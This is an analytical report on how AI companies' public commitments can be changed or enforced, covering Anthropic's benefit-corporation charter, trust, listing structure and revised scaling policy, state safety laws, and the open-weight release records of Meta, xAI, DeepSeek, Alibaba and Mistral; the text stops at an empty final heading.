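Anthropic has never promised to publish its models' weights, so its critics cannot accuse it of abandoning a plan to do so. Its promises concern safety and the public good, and it wrote them into its certificate of incorporation, a trust that elects most of its board, and a safety policy on its website. In February 2026, without needing permission from anyone outside the company, it withdrew the best-known part of that policy, a commitment to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind.

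### The purpose in the certificate

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC). In its 2021 certificate, its stated benefit was to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement", but the company later changed the ending to "the long term benefit of humanity" (Willison, 2026).

Both versions commit the company to building advanced AI, and only the word "responsibly" describes how it should do so. A director could cite the clause to support delaying a dangerous model or staying in business, but a permanent halt would be hard to justify under it. The directors must also balance this benefit against other interests, including profit. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) describes the result as "wiggle room".

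While Anthropic is unlisted, shareholders need 2% of its shares to sue over that balance. That stake would be worth about $30 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported in October 2026. California's attorney general can hold OpenAI's nonprofit to its purpose because the nonprofit's assets are charitable. Anthropic began as a business and has no charitable assets, so it avoided the kind of dispute OpenAI had over its restructuring, but no public official has the job of enforcing its mission.

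Anthropic reports more than the law requires. In Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), its president, Daniela Amodei, promised that the company would publish a report every year. The 2026 report assesses the company against five goals, the first of which is to solve the technical problems of AI safety. Anthropic chose the goals and assessed itself, though the Long-Term Benefit Trust contributed a closing commentary.

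### How the trust works

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains why the company wanted more than PBC status. The law allows a PBC's directors to consider the public, but only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them, so directors still have a strong incentive to please shareholders. To counter this, Anthropic issued a special class of shares, Class T, in 2023 to a trust whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trustees must use their powers to make Anthropic balance profit responsibly against its public purpose.

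Class T stock lets the trust elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a plan for the trust to fill one of five board seats, then two, then three. Anthropic promised it a majority within four years. The board has since grown to seven seats, and the trust now fills four. It gained its majority on 14 April 2026, as Anthropic announced at the time, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

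That majority lasted only a few weeks. Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026). So for more than four months the board had three directors from the trust (Narasimhan, Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell) and three elected by other shareholders (Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi), although the trust had the right to a majority. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest.

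Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, and each serves a one-year term. Of the original five, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remains. In October 2026 one seat was empty, and the other trustees were the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank.

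Trustees hold no equity in the company, as Anthropic (2026) repeated when Bernanke joined in July. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the seat became empty because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that the prospect of a job influenced his work as a trustee. Still, a ban on owning shares does little to keep trustees independent if they can move straight into senior posts at the company, and a cooling-off period would be an easy fix.

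The trust also has a right to advance notice of some transactions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the sale of shares carrying at least half the votes. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a reading of an earlier version of the certificate, found that the trust would get five calendar days to step in before such a share sale, and could do so only through the directors it elects. Five days is enough to call a board meeting, but hardly enough to recruit new directors if the existing ones favour the deal.

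### Who can change or end the trust

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and expected the trustees to agree to most changes to it. But it included "failsafe" provisions that let large supermajorities of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The majority required would rise as the trust gained board seats. Anthropic did not give the percentages in its 2023 account.

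AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that this omission mattered a great deal, because if a few investors could muster the votes, the trust would survive only as long as it did nothing they disliked. Anthropic had not publicly shown that they couldn't. The certificate of incorporation contains no override, and Class T stock lasts until the trust itself agrees to convert it, so loops concluded that the override had to be in the trust agreement, which was then secret. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* report, still described the trust's terms as undisclosed on 22 October 2026.

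Four days later Anthropic filed to list its shares on the Nasdaq exchange. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, lists the trust agreement and an agreement among the founders among the 33 exhibits, so the complaint that the trust agreement is secret is out of date. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company described a new share structure, which would take effect with the listing:

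| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose | No |
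| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The trust and the founders would together elect every director. Public investors' votes would normally not affect the result, but if most founders cannot agree, the founders' share is voted in the same proportions as the Class A shares. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the founders' share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders still at the company. The trust's share does not expire.

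In 2023 the obvious danger to the trust was that Amazon, Google and other investors would vote it away. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that under the new structure investors could not outvote the founders, but the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Needing the employees' support is a real check on the founders, but it would probably fail in the situation OpenAI's board faced in November 2023, when nearly the whole staff sided with the chief executive against the directors. Anthropic's employees would have a vote, so they would not need to threaten to resign as OpenAI's did.

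The stated purpose is harder to remove than the trust might be. The founders' 50.1% would be enough to pass a shareholder vote on an amendment, but the board has to propose it first. The trust's appointees will be a majority of the board if the trust fills all its seats.

The listing also gives management an unexpected benefit from the trust. Because the trust controls most board seats, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and doesn't require it to have an independent nominating committee. KSL reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. The trust still makes its own choices, but independent committees exist to prevent company presidents from helping to nominate directors.

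Some terms remain unpublished. loops inferred that the trust is a party to a Voting Agreement, which might oblige it to choose certain directors, and Rijo's list includes no document of that name. Such agreements often end when a company goes public, so this one may soon end too. Anthropic also blacked out parts of its commercial contracts, including the revenue targets to which Google can tie $30 billion of funding, so outsiders cannot work out how much money a long pause would cost the company. Google can rely on its contract if revenue falls short, but the public has no similar contract covering safety.

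### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when the company was worth about $4 billion. The policy sorted models into safety levels, based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. For each level, Anthropic listed abilities to test for, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, and the protections those abilities would require. It would repeat the tests during training, and if a model was about to reach the next level before the protections were ready, the company would have to stop training until they were. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes Anthropic's statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models when scaling outpaces safety measures.

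The policy had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 had reached the third level, and released it with that level's stricter security and filters. But the protections were ready in time, so the release did not test whether Anthropic would stop and wait for them.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which separated what the company would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do, and put many of the strictest safeguards in the second group. Anthropic no longer promised to stop whenever its own protections were inadequate, but it kept a narrower promise to delay if it judged both that it was clearly ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised regular public reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap of safety goals that it would try to meet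 but did not treat as hard commitments.

Suppose Anthropic is training a model that could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and reliable filters are three months away. A rival has a similar model and no filters. Under the 2023 wording, Anthropic stops training for three months. Under the 2026 wording, Anthropic can publish its assessment of the danger and keep training, because it is not clearly ahead of its rival.

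Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses influence and the ability to study the strongest models. Companies probably can't provide some of the planned protections, such as security against the best-funded government hackers, without state help. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped in 2023, and the company's tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold.

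The last two reasons are good grounds for rewriting a policy. The argument about rivals is weaker, because the promise was meant to hold when competition made pausing difficult. Anthropic had also considered the problem in 2023 and allowed itself a much smaller exception, which did not cover ordinary commercial competition. It applied only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards a catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments.

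*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recounts that people in the field came to compare such policies to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens safely. One longtime critic recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". Those employees were wrong about its legal force, and some people may have taken jobs there because of it. Anthropic did announce the change openly, and a defender could fairly say that an honest revision is better than a promise the company expects to break, but neither point helps anyone who had relied on the original policy.

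The new risk reports at least give outsiders something to examine. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has already questioned the method behind one of them (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

### Why nobody outside could sue

The policy was a document on Anthropic's website, and its own rules let the board change it after consulting the trust. No customer had paid for a promise to pause, and Anthropic had no donors who could argue that they had given money on that condition. An employee who joined because of the policy would have needed a term in an employment contract to enforce it. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes an anonymous channel through which staff can report suspected breaches of the policy, but the reports go to Anthropic itself, and revising the policy is not a breach of it.

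Anthropic published the new text and explained it, so a deception claim would also have failed unless someone could show that the company never meant to keep the promise. Shareholders could have argued that the directors had balanced profit and mission badly, but PBC law requires little more than a reasoned case for the change, which the directors had.

Only the trust had both the independence and the power to object. The revision came seven weeks before the trust's appointees became a majority of the board. Even with that majority, the trust could only have replaced directors or hoped they would vote against the change.

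### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act add

Two state laws now give some published safety policies legal force. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework, such as by skipping a test it had committed to run before release. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects certain employees who report dangers to the authorities.

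But the lab can still change the rule. SB 53 requires a developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It doesn't require the new version to be as strict as the old one. Anthropic's February revision came nearly two months after the law took effect, and the law didn't prevent it.

The duty also applies only to the document a company designates as its framework. Anthropic published a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework* for SB 53 in December 2025 and continued to treat the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A lab can therefore put the promises it is sure it can keep in the legal document and more ambitious ones elsewhere. The ban on false statements limits this somewhat, because a lab that misdescribes how it manages catastrophic risk could be liable wherever the statement appears.

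New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers above the same revenue threshold must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. A fine of that size would not deter the company, but an official finding that it had broken its own safety rules might, especially if it risked losing customers who chose it for its reputation.

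Enforcement also depends on the attorney general learning of violations. Whistleblowers help with that, though audits would help more. A similar Illinois law will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

These laws therefore make a safety policy partly enforceable. An official can punish a lab for ignoring its policy while the policy is in force, but cannot stop the lab from changing it. Congress could remove even this limited enforcement by overriding state law. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic drafted a federal bill that would have overridden much of that state law. He thought the leaked draft was stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than no bill.

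### The November statement and the delay

On 18 November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026), the signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February revision. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker signed, as did people who want AI to develop faster. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

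Anthropic's own filing supports the charge that the company is racing. Mowshowitz reads its core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and notes that the company warns investors it will lose to rivals if it fails at this. He also reads Anthropic as having treated slowing down as something for the whole industry to do, rather than for one company alone.

Twelve days after the statement, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities.

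No legal duty required any of this. The February policy probably didn't either, since Mowshowitz describes Anthropic as struggling against OpenAI in the third quarter, which suggests it had no clear lead. PBC status did give the directors some protection against a shareholder who sued over lost revenue.

Smaller-scale research continued during the training delay, and the AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The pause on releases may cost Anthropic more, because it holds back products. The 14-day wait comes closest to addressing the critics' complaint about self-improvement, but it is short, and Anthropic can end the experiment when it likes.

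The statement and the announcement are compatible, because a company can slow down for six weeks and still be racing. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic's managers will make some sacrifice for safety without being forced to, even just before a listing, when investors are watching closely, but not that anyone could make them do it or stop them from resuming early.

No public account credits the trust with the delay or describes it objecting to the February revision. It has elected directors and chosen new trustees, and two of its appointees, Narasimhan and Liddell, formed the board's safety and risk committee in October. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic's filing expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees could have advised privately for or against either decision. If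 the trust had still not filled Kreps's seat by late November, Dario Amodei could have won a divided vote on the delay with the support of only his sister and Razavi.

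## Meta and xAI: openness as a company policy

Unlike Anthropic, which put its safety promises in a formal policy, Meta and xAI made most of their promises about openness in essays, interviews and social media posts by their chief executives, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. Meta published the weights of its main language models for about three years, then kept its first flagship model of 2026 closed. xAI published two older versions of its Grok model but missed the date it had set for publishing a third. It also gave up its status as a public benefit corporation without announcing it.

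### How Llama became open

Meta introduced its Llama language models in February 2023 (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). At first, it gave the weights only to researchers who applied, and only for noncommercial use. About a week later, someone posted them on the forum 4chan. In July 2023, Meta let the public download Llama 2 and use it commercially. Llama 3 followed in April 2024, and Llama 3.1 in July. The largest version of Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters and performed nearly as well as the best closed models of the time.

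Zuckerberg published an essay with Llama 3.1, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024). He called Llama open source, though by the Open Source Initiative's definition it was only open-weight. He argued that open models would spread the benefits of AI and be safer, but he also explained why publishing them was good for Meta:

- Apple's control of the iPhone had limited what Meta could build, and he did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way.
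- Outside developers would improve Llama and make it cheaper to run.
- Competition was so intense that giving away one model would not give up much of an advantage.
- Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so publishing them would not cost it revenue.

Meta is an ordinary for-profit company with no stated public-benefit purpose, so it needed reasons like these to justify giving away something so expensive. They were good reasons in 2024, but they depended on the market and on Meta's own products, and both could change. Zuckerberg had also kept the option to stop releasing models. In April 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had not committed to releasing everything Meta built, and that Meta would withhold a model if publishing it would be irresponsible.

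### What the Llama licence gives developers

The licence gave developers firmer rights than the essay did. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), released with the models on 25 September 2024, lets developers copy, modify and distribute Llama 3.2 free of charge and build products with it. They must display "Built with Llama".

A company needs Meta's separate permission to use a Llama version if it and its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before that version's release. Meta can refuse for any reason. The limit affects only a few very large companies, such as Google and Apple, most of which compete with Meta. Meta applies the test only once for each version. A start-up with two million users in August 2024 could grow to 800 million and keep using Llama 3.2, but it would then need permission for any new version released with the same clause.

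The licence also requires users to follow an acceptable-use policy, which forbids uses such as weapons development, warfare, espionage, fraud and disinformation. Meta has trouble enforcing these bans once people have downloaded a model. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted an earlier Llama model for military use, which Meta said was unauthorised. A few days later Meta announced that it would make an exception to its policy and let US national security agencies and their contractors use Llama.

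If a developer breaches the licence, Meta can terminate it, and the developer must then delete the model and stop using it. The licence also ends for anyone who sues claiming that Llama infringes their intellectual property. The downloaded files still work after the licence ends, so to stop someone from using them, Meta would have to discover the use and go to court, separately for each user.

Under the Llama 3.2 licence, a change in business strategy does not give Meta the right to terminate. A developer who followed the terms in 2024 can still run the model now. But the licence covers only that version, and Meta supplies it "as is", with no promise to fix it or publish a successor.

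### From caution to closed flagships

On 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human ability, would raise new safety concerns, so Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, took this as a sign that Meta might publish less. On an earnings call the same day, Zuckerberg added a commercial reason, saying that some models had become too large for most outsiders to use and that sharing them might mainly help competitors. He still expected Meta to release leading open models.

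Meta released its next flagship, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. It offered the model through its app and website and gave selected users private access to an API, according to its technical post *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026). In that post, Meta did not mention publishing the weights or explain why it was withholding them. In a newsroom post about the launch, it described the model as "purpose-built for Meta's products". Fortune (2026) pointed out that Muse Spark was even more proprietary than rivals' paid models. Meta said it hoped to open-source future versions. Zuckerberg wrote on Threads that the Muse family would include "new open source models", according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

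Meta has since published some Muse models and kept others closed:

| Model | Release in 2026 | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | Closed |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August | Closed at launch |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August | Published under the Apache 2.0 licence |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October | Closed |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October | Published under Meta's own Muse Model License |

Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a laptop, alongside *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay in which Zuckerberg wrote that the company would "resume releasing some open source models soon". According to *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026), Meta also promised to publish weights for Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched as a closed model five days earlier.

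Meta apparently kept that promise with Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters that can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Its licence has "limited commercial terms" that let "many developers" use the model for free, so others presumably have to pay or ask permission. The Apache licence for Muse Glimmer has no such limit. Chen (2026) rightly mentions the conditions in the headline, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*.

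Meta did not publish the weights of Muse Wonder, the more advanced model it had launched three days before Muse Spark Open. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, cited security and performance as reasons. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models*, describes Muse Wonder as a model for running personal and professional agents. Such agents were the main product Zuckerberg promised in his August essay.

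### Why Meta changed course

Safety probably explains only part of the change. In April Meta found Muse Spark "within safe margins" for every severe risk it measured, "given its deployment context". That context matters because Meta can filter requests to a model on its own servers, while someone who downloads the weights can remove the filters. Still, Meta published a newer Muse Spark six months later, after extra safety training. If danger had been the main obstacle in April, Meta could have said so and explained what further work the model needed.

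The commercial reasons are easier to trace. In his 2024 essay, Zuckerberg argued that Meta would lose little by giving a model away, since competition was so fast that rivals would soon catch up. In August 2026 he still thought rivals copied innovations within months, but concluded that "maintaining even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". Meta published Muse Spark Open 71 days after launching Muse Spark 1.2, so it had kept the model to itself for slightly more than two months.

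Meta had also begun to sell access to its models. It now runs a paid API and has a coding tool, Muse Code, and Zuckerberg plans to auction extra computing power to users who want more than the free service. This makes his 2024 argument that publishing a model would not cost Meta revenue much weaker. Openness may also have helped Meta less than it hoped. According to Ars Technica, users had a "middling" response to Llama, and outside developers have little reason to improve a model they don't much like.

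But Meta still has business reasons to publish some models. Patience describes Meta's open models as a way to reach people on hardware the company doesn't control, which fits Zuckerberg's old complaint about Apple. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that he also wanted the US to lower barriers for open models so they could compete with Chinese ones.

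In the August essay, Zuckerberg called it dangerous for leading labs to train powerful models and "[keep] them for themselves". But he promised to distribute superintelligence mainly through free or affordable products, and gave open source a smaller role. OpenAI gave itself similar flexibility when it replaced "open source" with "distribute" in its certificate of incorporation.

Zuckerberg also announced that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and check whether each release met them. This could make a careless release less likely. But he did not say that the directors could order Meta to publish a model, and he controls a majority of the votes that elect them.

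### What a disappointed developer could claim

Many developers had built on Llama and expected Meta to keep publishing better versions. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Muse Spark as Meta's first AI model in a year, so they had already waited a long time for a successor to Llama 4. Osmani, a software engineer, wrote that Muse Spark's closed release had "landed as a loss" for many people. He understood Meta's caution but hoped it would reconsider.

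The most natural legal argument for developers who built on Llama would be promissory estoppel, which lets a court enforce a promise without a contract if someone reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss. California courts require the promise to be clear, so a developer that had spent $400,000 on software for Llama would have to show that Meta had clearly promised to publish the next version. Zuckerberg's 2024 essay expressed a commitment to open-source AI but did not promise a particular future model by a particular date, and he had publicly said he might stop releasing models openly. The developer could also keep using the Llama version it already had. It could fairly argue that Meta had encouraged developers to invest in Llama and had benefited from their work, but it would still need to show a clear promise.

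Meta's August 2026 promise to publish Muse Spark 1.2 was much more specific. If Meta had broken it, a developer who had bought computers to run the model would have had a better case. A court would probably have awarded at most the money the developer had wasted, rather than ordering Meta to publish the weights.

Consumer law forbids companies from deceiving customers, but a company can change a plan it sincerely announced without having deceived anyone. The Federal Trade Commission can sue over deception under federal law, while private plaintiffs usually have to rely on state law. California's main statutes require them to have lost money or property because of the deception, which would be hard to show for someone who downloaded Llama for free. A false statement about an existing product, such as calling a model "open source" despite a restrictive licence, would be easier to challenge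 than an abandoned plan, but a developer who could have read the licence would still have a weak case.

Federal securities law protects people who buy or sell shares, so a developer who never traded Meta's shares could not use it. An investor would have to prove that Meta knowingly or recklessly made an important false statement that caused the investor a financial loss. But the investor might have made money from Meta's decision to close a valuable model. The law also gives considerable protection to a public company's forecasts if they come with proper warnings.

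### xAI's public benefit status

xAI initially had a more formal commitment to the public than Meta. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), from Nevada's official business portal, dates the formation of X.AI Corp. to 9 March 2023. According to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which relied on a CNBC report, Musk incorporated it as a PBC. Nevada calls this kind of company a "benefit corporation".

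xAI's stated purpose was to have a "material positive impact" on society and the environment overall. The Decoder reported that Nevada law required it to have an outsider assess its progress every year and to publish a report. The purpose did not mention AI, safety or openness, so a shareholder could hardly have used it to make xAI publish a model.

In May 2024 xAI gave up its PBC status, according to state records described by MediaPost. A Nevada company does this by amending its articles of incorporation, which normally requires two-thirds of the votes in each class of shares. Musk therefore needed enough votes from his own shares and other investors, but he didn't need approval from users or the public. His first lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission was then still pending.

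A nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology later found the filings. According to a news video on Dailymotion, the group accused xAI of using PBC status for publicity, and xAI never published the reports that PBCs are legally expected to publish. In May 2025, a year after xAI gave up PBC status, Musk's lawyer was still describing it as a PBC in court filings against OpenAI, apparently unaware of the change.

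Losing PBC status probably had little effect on what xAI did, because its purpose was so vague and Musk had so much control. The annual report would have been one of the few ways for outsiders to check on the company, but xAI apparently failed to publish it even while it was a PBC.

### What Musk promised about Grok

Musk's promises about Grok were easier to test. When xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025, he said it would generally open-source each version once the next was fully available. He later gave approximate dates for particular models:

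| Model | Musk's promise | What xAI published |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | March 2024: that week | Weights and code in March 2024, under the Apache 2.0 licence |
| Grok 2.5 | Early August 2025: Grok 2 would be open source soon | Weights in August 2025, under xAI's own licence |
| Grok 3 | August 2025: in about six months | Apparently nothing by early December 2026 |

xAI essentially kept the first promise. It released the weights of Grok-1, which had 314 billion parameters, about four months after it introduced the model to users. The Apache licence let companies use Grok-1 commercially and build competing models from it.

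xAI's second release was more restricted. Musk wrote that Grok 2.5 "is now open source", but xAI had published the weights under a licence too restrictive to make the model open source in the usual sense. The licence forbids users to train, create or improve other AI models with Grok 2.5, according to Tech Edition's *xAI makes Grok 2.5 open source as Grok 3 release nears*. Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months* describes it as noncommercial, and an AI engineer quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* called it "custom with some anti-competitive terms".

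Musk promised to open-source Grok 3 in six months, which set a deadline of February 2026 (Alomar, 2025, *Grok 3 will be out in six months, says Elon Musk*). That month someone on X asked him whether xAI would open-source it, and he answered "Yes". He was only repeating the pledge, though TechBriefly (2026) treated his answer as fulfilling it. Months later, *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, a summary of a Reddit discussion, described Grok 3 as still available mainly through proprietary interfaces. The press appears not to have reported a release since.

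SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI in the same month that the Grok 3 weights were due. By July, SpaceX was preparing to release Grok 4.5 to the public, according to PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026). Grok 3 was therefore overdue under Musk's general rule as well as his six-month estimate. There is no good evidence on whether the merger caused the delay. A merger normally leaves a company's contractual duties in place, but a post on X offering free weights was probably not a contract.

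A developer who relied on Musk's Grok 3 promise would have a somewhat better estoppel claim than one who relied on Zuckerberg's 2024 essay, because Musk named the model and an approximate date. But he did not promise a particular licence. After the restrictions on Grok 2.5, a business that spent heavily on the assumption that it could use Grok 3 freely would have struggled to show that its reliance was reasonable.

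xAI has published other software, including the code for its Grok Build programming tool. Willison, in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, recounts that it did so shortly after users discovered that the tool could upload their private files to xAI's servers. Releasing the code let outsiders inspect the tool, but it did not give them the weights of the models behind it.

### How the changes reached outsiders

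More than eight months before Muse Spark, Zuckerberg warned that Meta might publish less, so developers had some time to prepare, even though his letter was vague. xAI dropped its PBC status without announcing it, and the public learned of the change only in August 2025, about 15 months later. Anyone who remembered Musk's date for Grok 3 could see that he had missed it, but he gave no public explanation comparable to Zuckerberg's.

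At both companies, shareholders had the best chance to object, while developers had no vote. Meta's shareholders could complain or sell, but Zuckerberg could outvote them, and they had little reason to want Meta to give models away. xAI's investors could have voted against dropping its PBC status and, while it remained a PBC, could have argued that its directors were neglecting the public benefit.

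Developers kept the weights they had downloaded. The Apache licence's copyright permission is irrevocable, so neither company can withdraw permission to use Muse Glimmer or Grok-1 from people who follow the terms. The Llama and Grok 2.5 licences contain restrictions that users have to watch for. Meta's published models are much closer to its current ones than xAI's are. Developers could download a version of Muse Spark 1.2 about ten weeks after Meta launched it. The newest Grok model they could download, Grok 2.5, had been xAI's best model in 2024.

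## DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral: who gains when weights are published

Chinese companies have replaced Meta as the main source of open-weight models and now produce most of the widely used ones. They include DeepSeek, which the hedge fund manager Liang Wenfeng founded in 2023, and Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud computing group. Mistral, a French start-up also founded in 2023, is the best-known European developer of such models. All three publish weights under company policies that they can change when they choose, so how long they continue depends largely on what they gain from it.

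### What each company publishes and sells

| | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights it publishes | Its main models | Many small and medium-sized Qwen models, and some large ones | Most small models and, in December 2025, its largest |
| Usual licence | MIT | Apache 2.0, with other terms for some models | Apache 2.0, with stricter terms for some models |
| What it has kept closed | Training data | Training data, Qwen4-Max and some earlier large models | Training data and several commercial models |
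| Main income | Paid API | Paid API, cloud computing and apps | Paid API, subscriptions and custom systems for companies and governments |

DeepSeek describes itself as a research team "adhering to an open-source approach". Its MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell its models, provided they keep the copyright notice. Unlike Meta's Llama licence, it sets no limit on company size. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, consider this notable while other developers' licences are becoming more restrictive.

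DeepSeek had no outside investors until June 2026, when it raised over $7 billion. Dina (2026), in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*, reports that Liang put in a controlling share himself. By November, DeepSeek had raised nearly $16 billion more, partly from powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Liang's control lets him keep publishing weights even if this costs DeepSeek revenue, but he now has outside investors who may object.

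Alibaba has alternated between publishing its models' weights and withholding them. In July 2025 it published a model with 235 billion parameters, but two months later it offered the larger Qwen3-Max only through an API. On 3 August 2026 it launched Qwen3.8-Max and promised to publish the weights the following week (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). Four days later, TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) described a plan to charge large commercial users a share of their revenue. On 16 November, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max and kept its weights closed.

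*Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts the closed release with earlier Qwen flagships, though Qwen3-Max was also closed. Qwen4-Max's API price is 25% lower than the overseas launch price of Qwen3.8-Max, so Alibaba has not used the closure to charge more. But no other cloud company can sell access to Qwen4-Max without Alibaba's permission. Alibaba still publishes the weights of smaller models, most recently Qwen4-35B-A3B in early December.

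Mistral moved the other way in 2025. It had published its first model under the Apache licence in 2023, then released its flagship, Mistral Large, as a closed model in February 2024. It released the weights of the next version for research only. In December 2025 it published Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, under the Apache licence. But that same month it released a large coding model, Devstral 2, under a licence that excludes companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Those companies have to buy a licence or use Mistral's API, so Mistral can still earn money from weights it has published.

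### DeepSeek's new conditions

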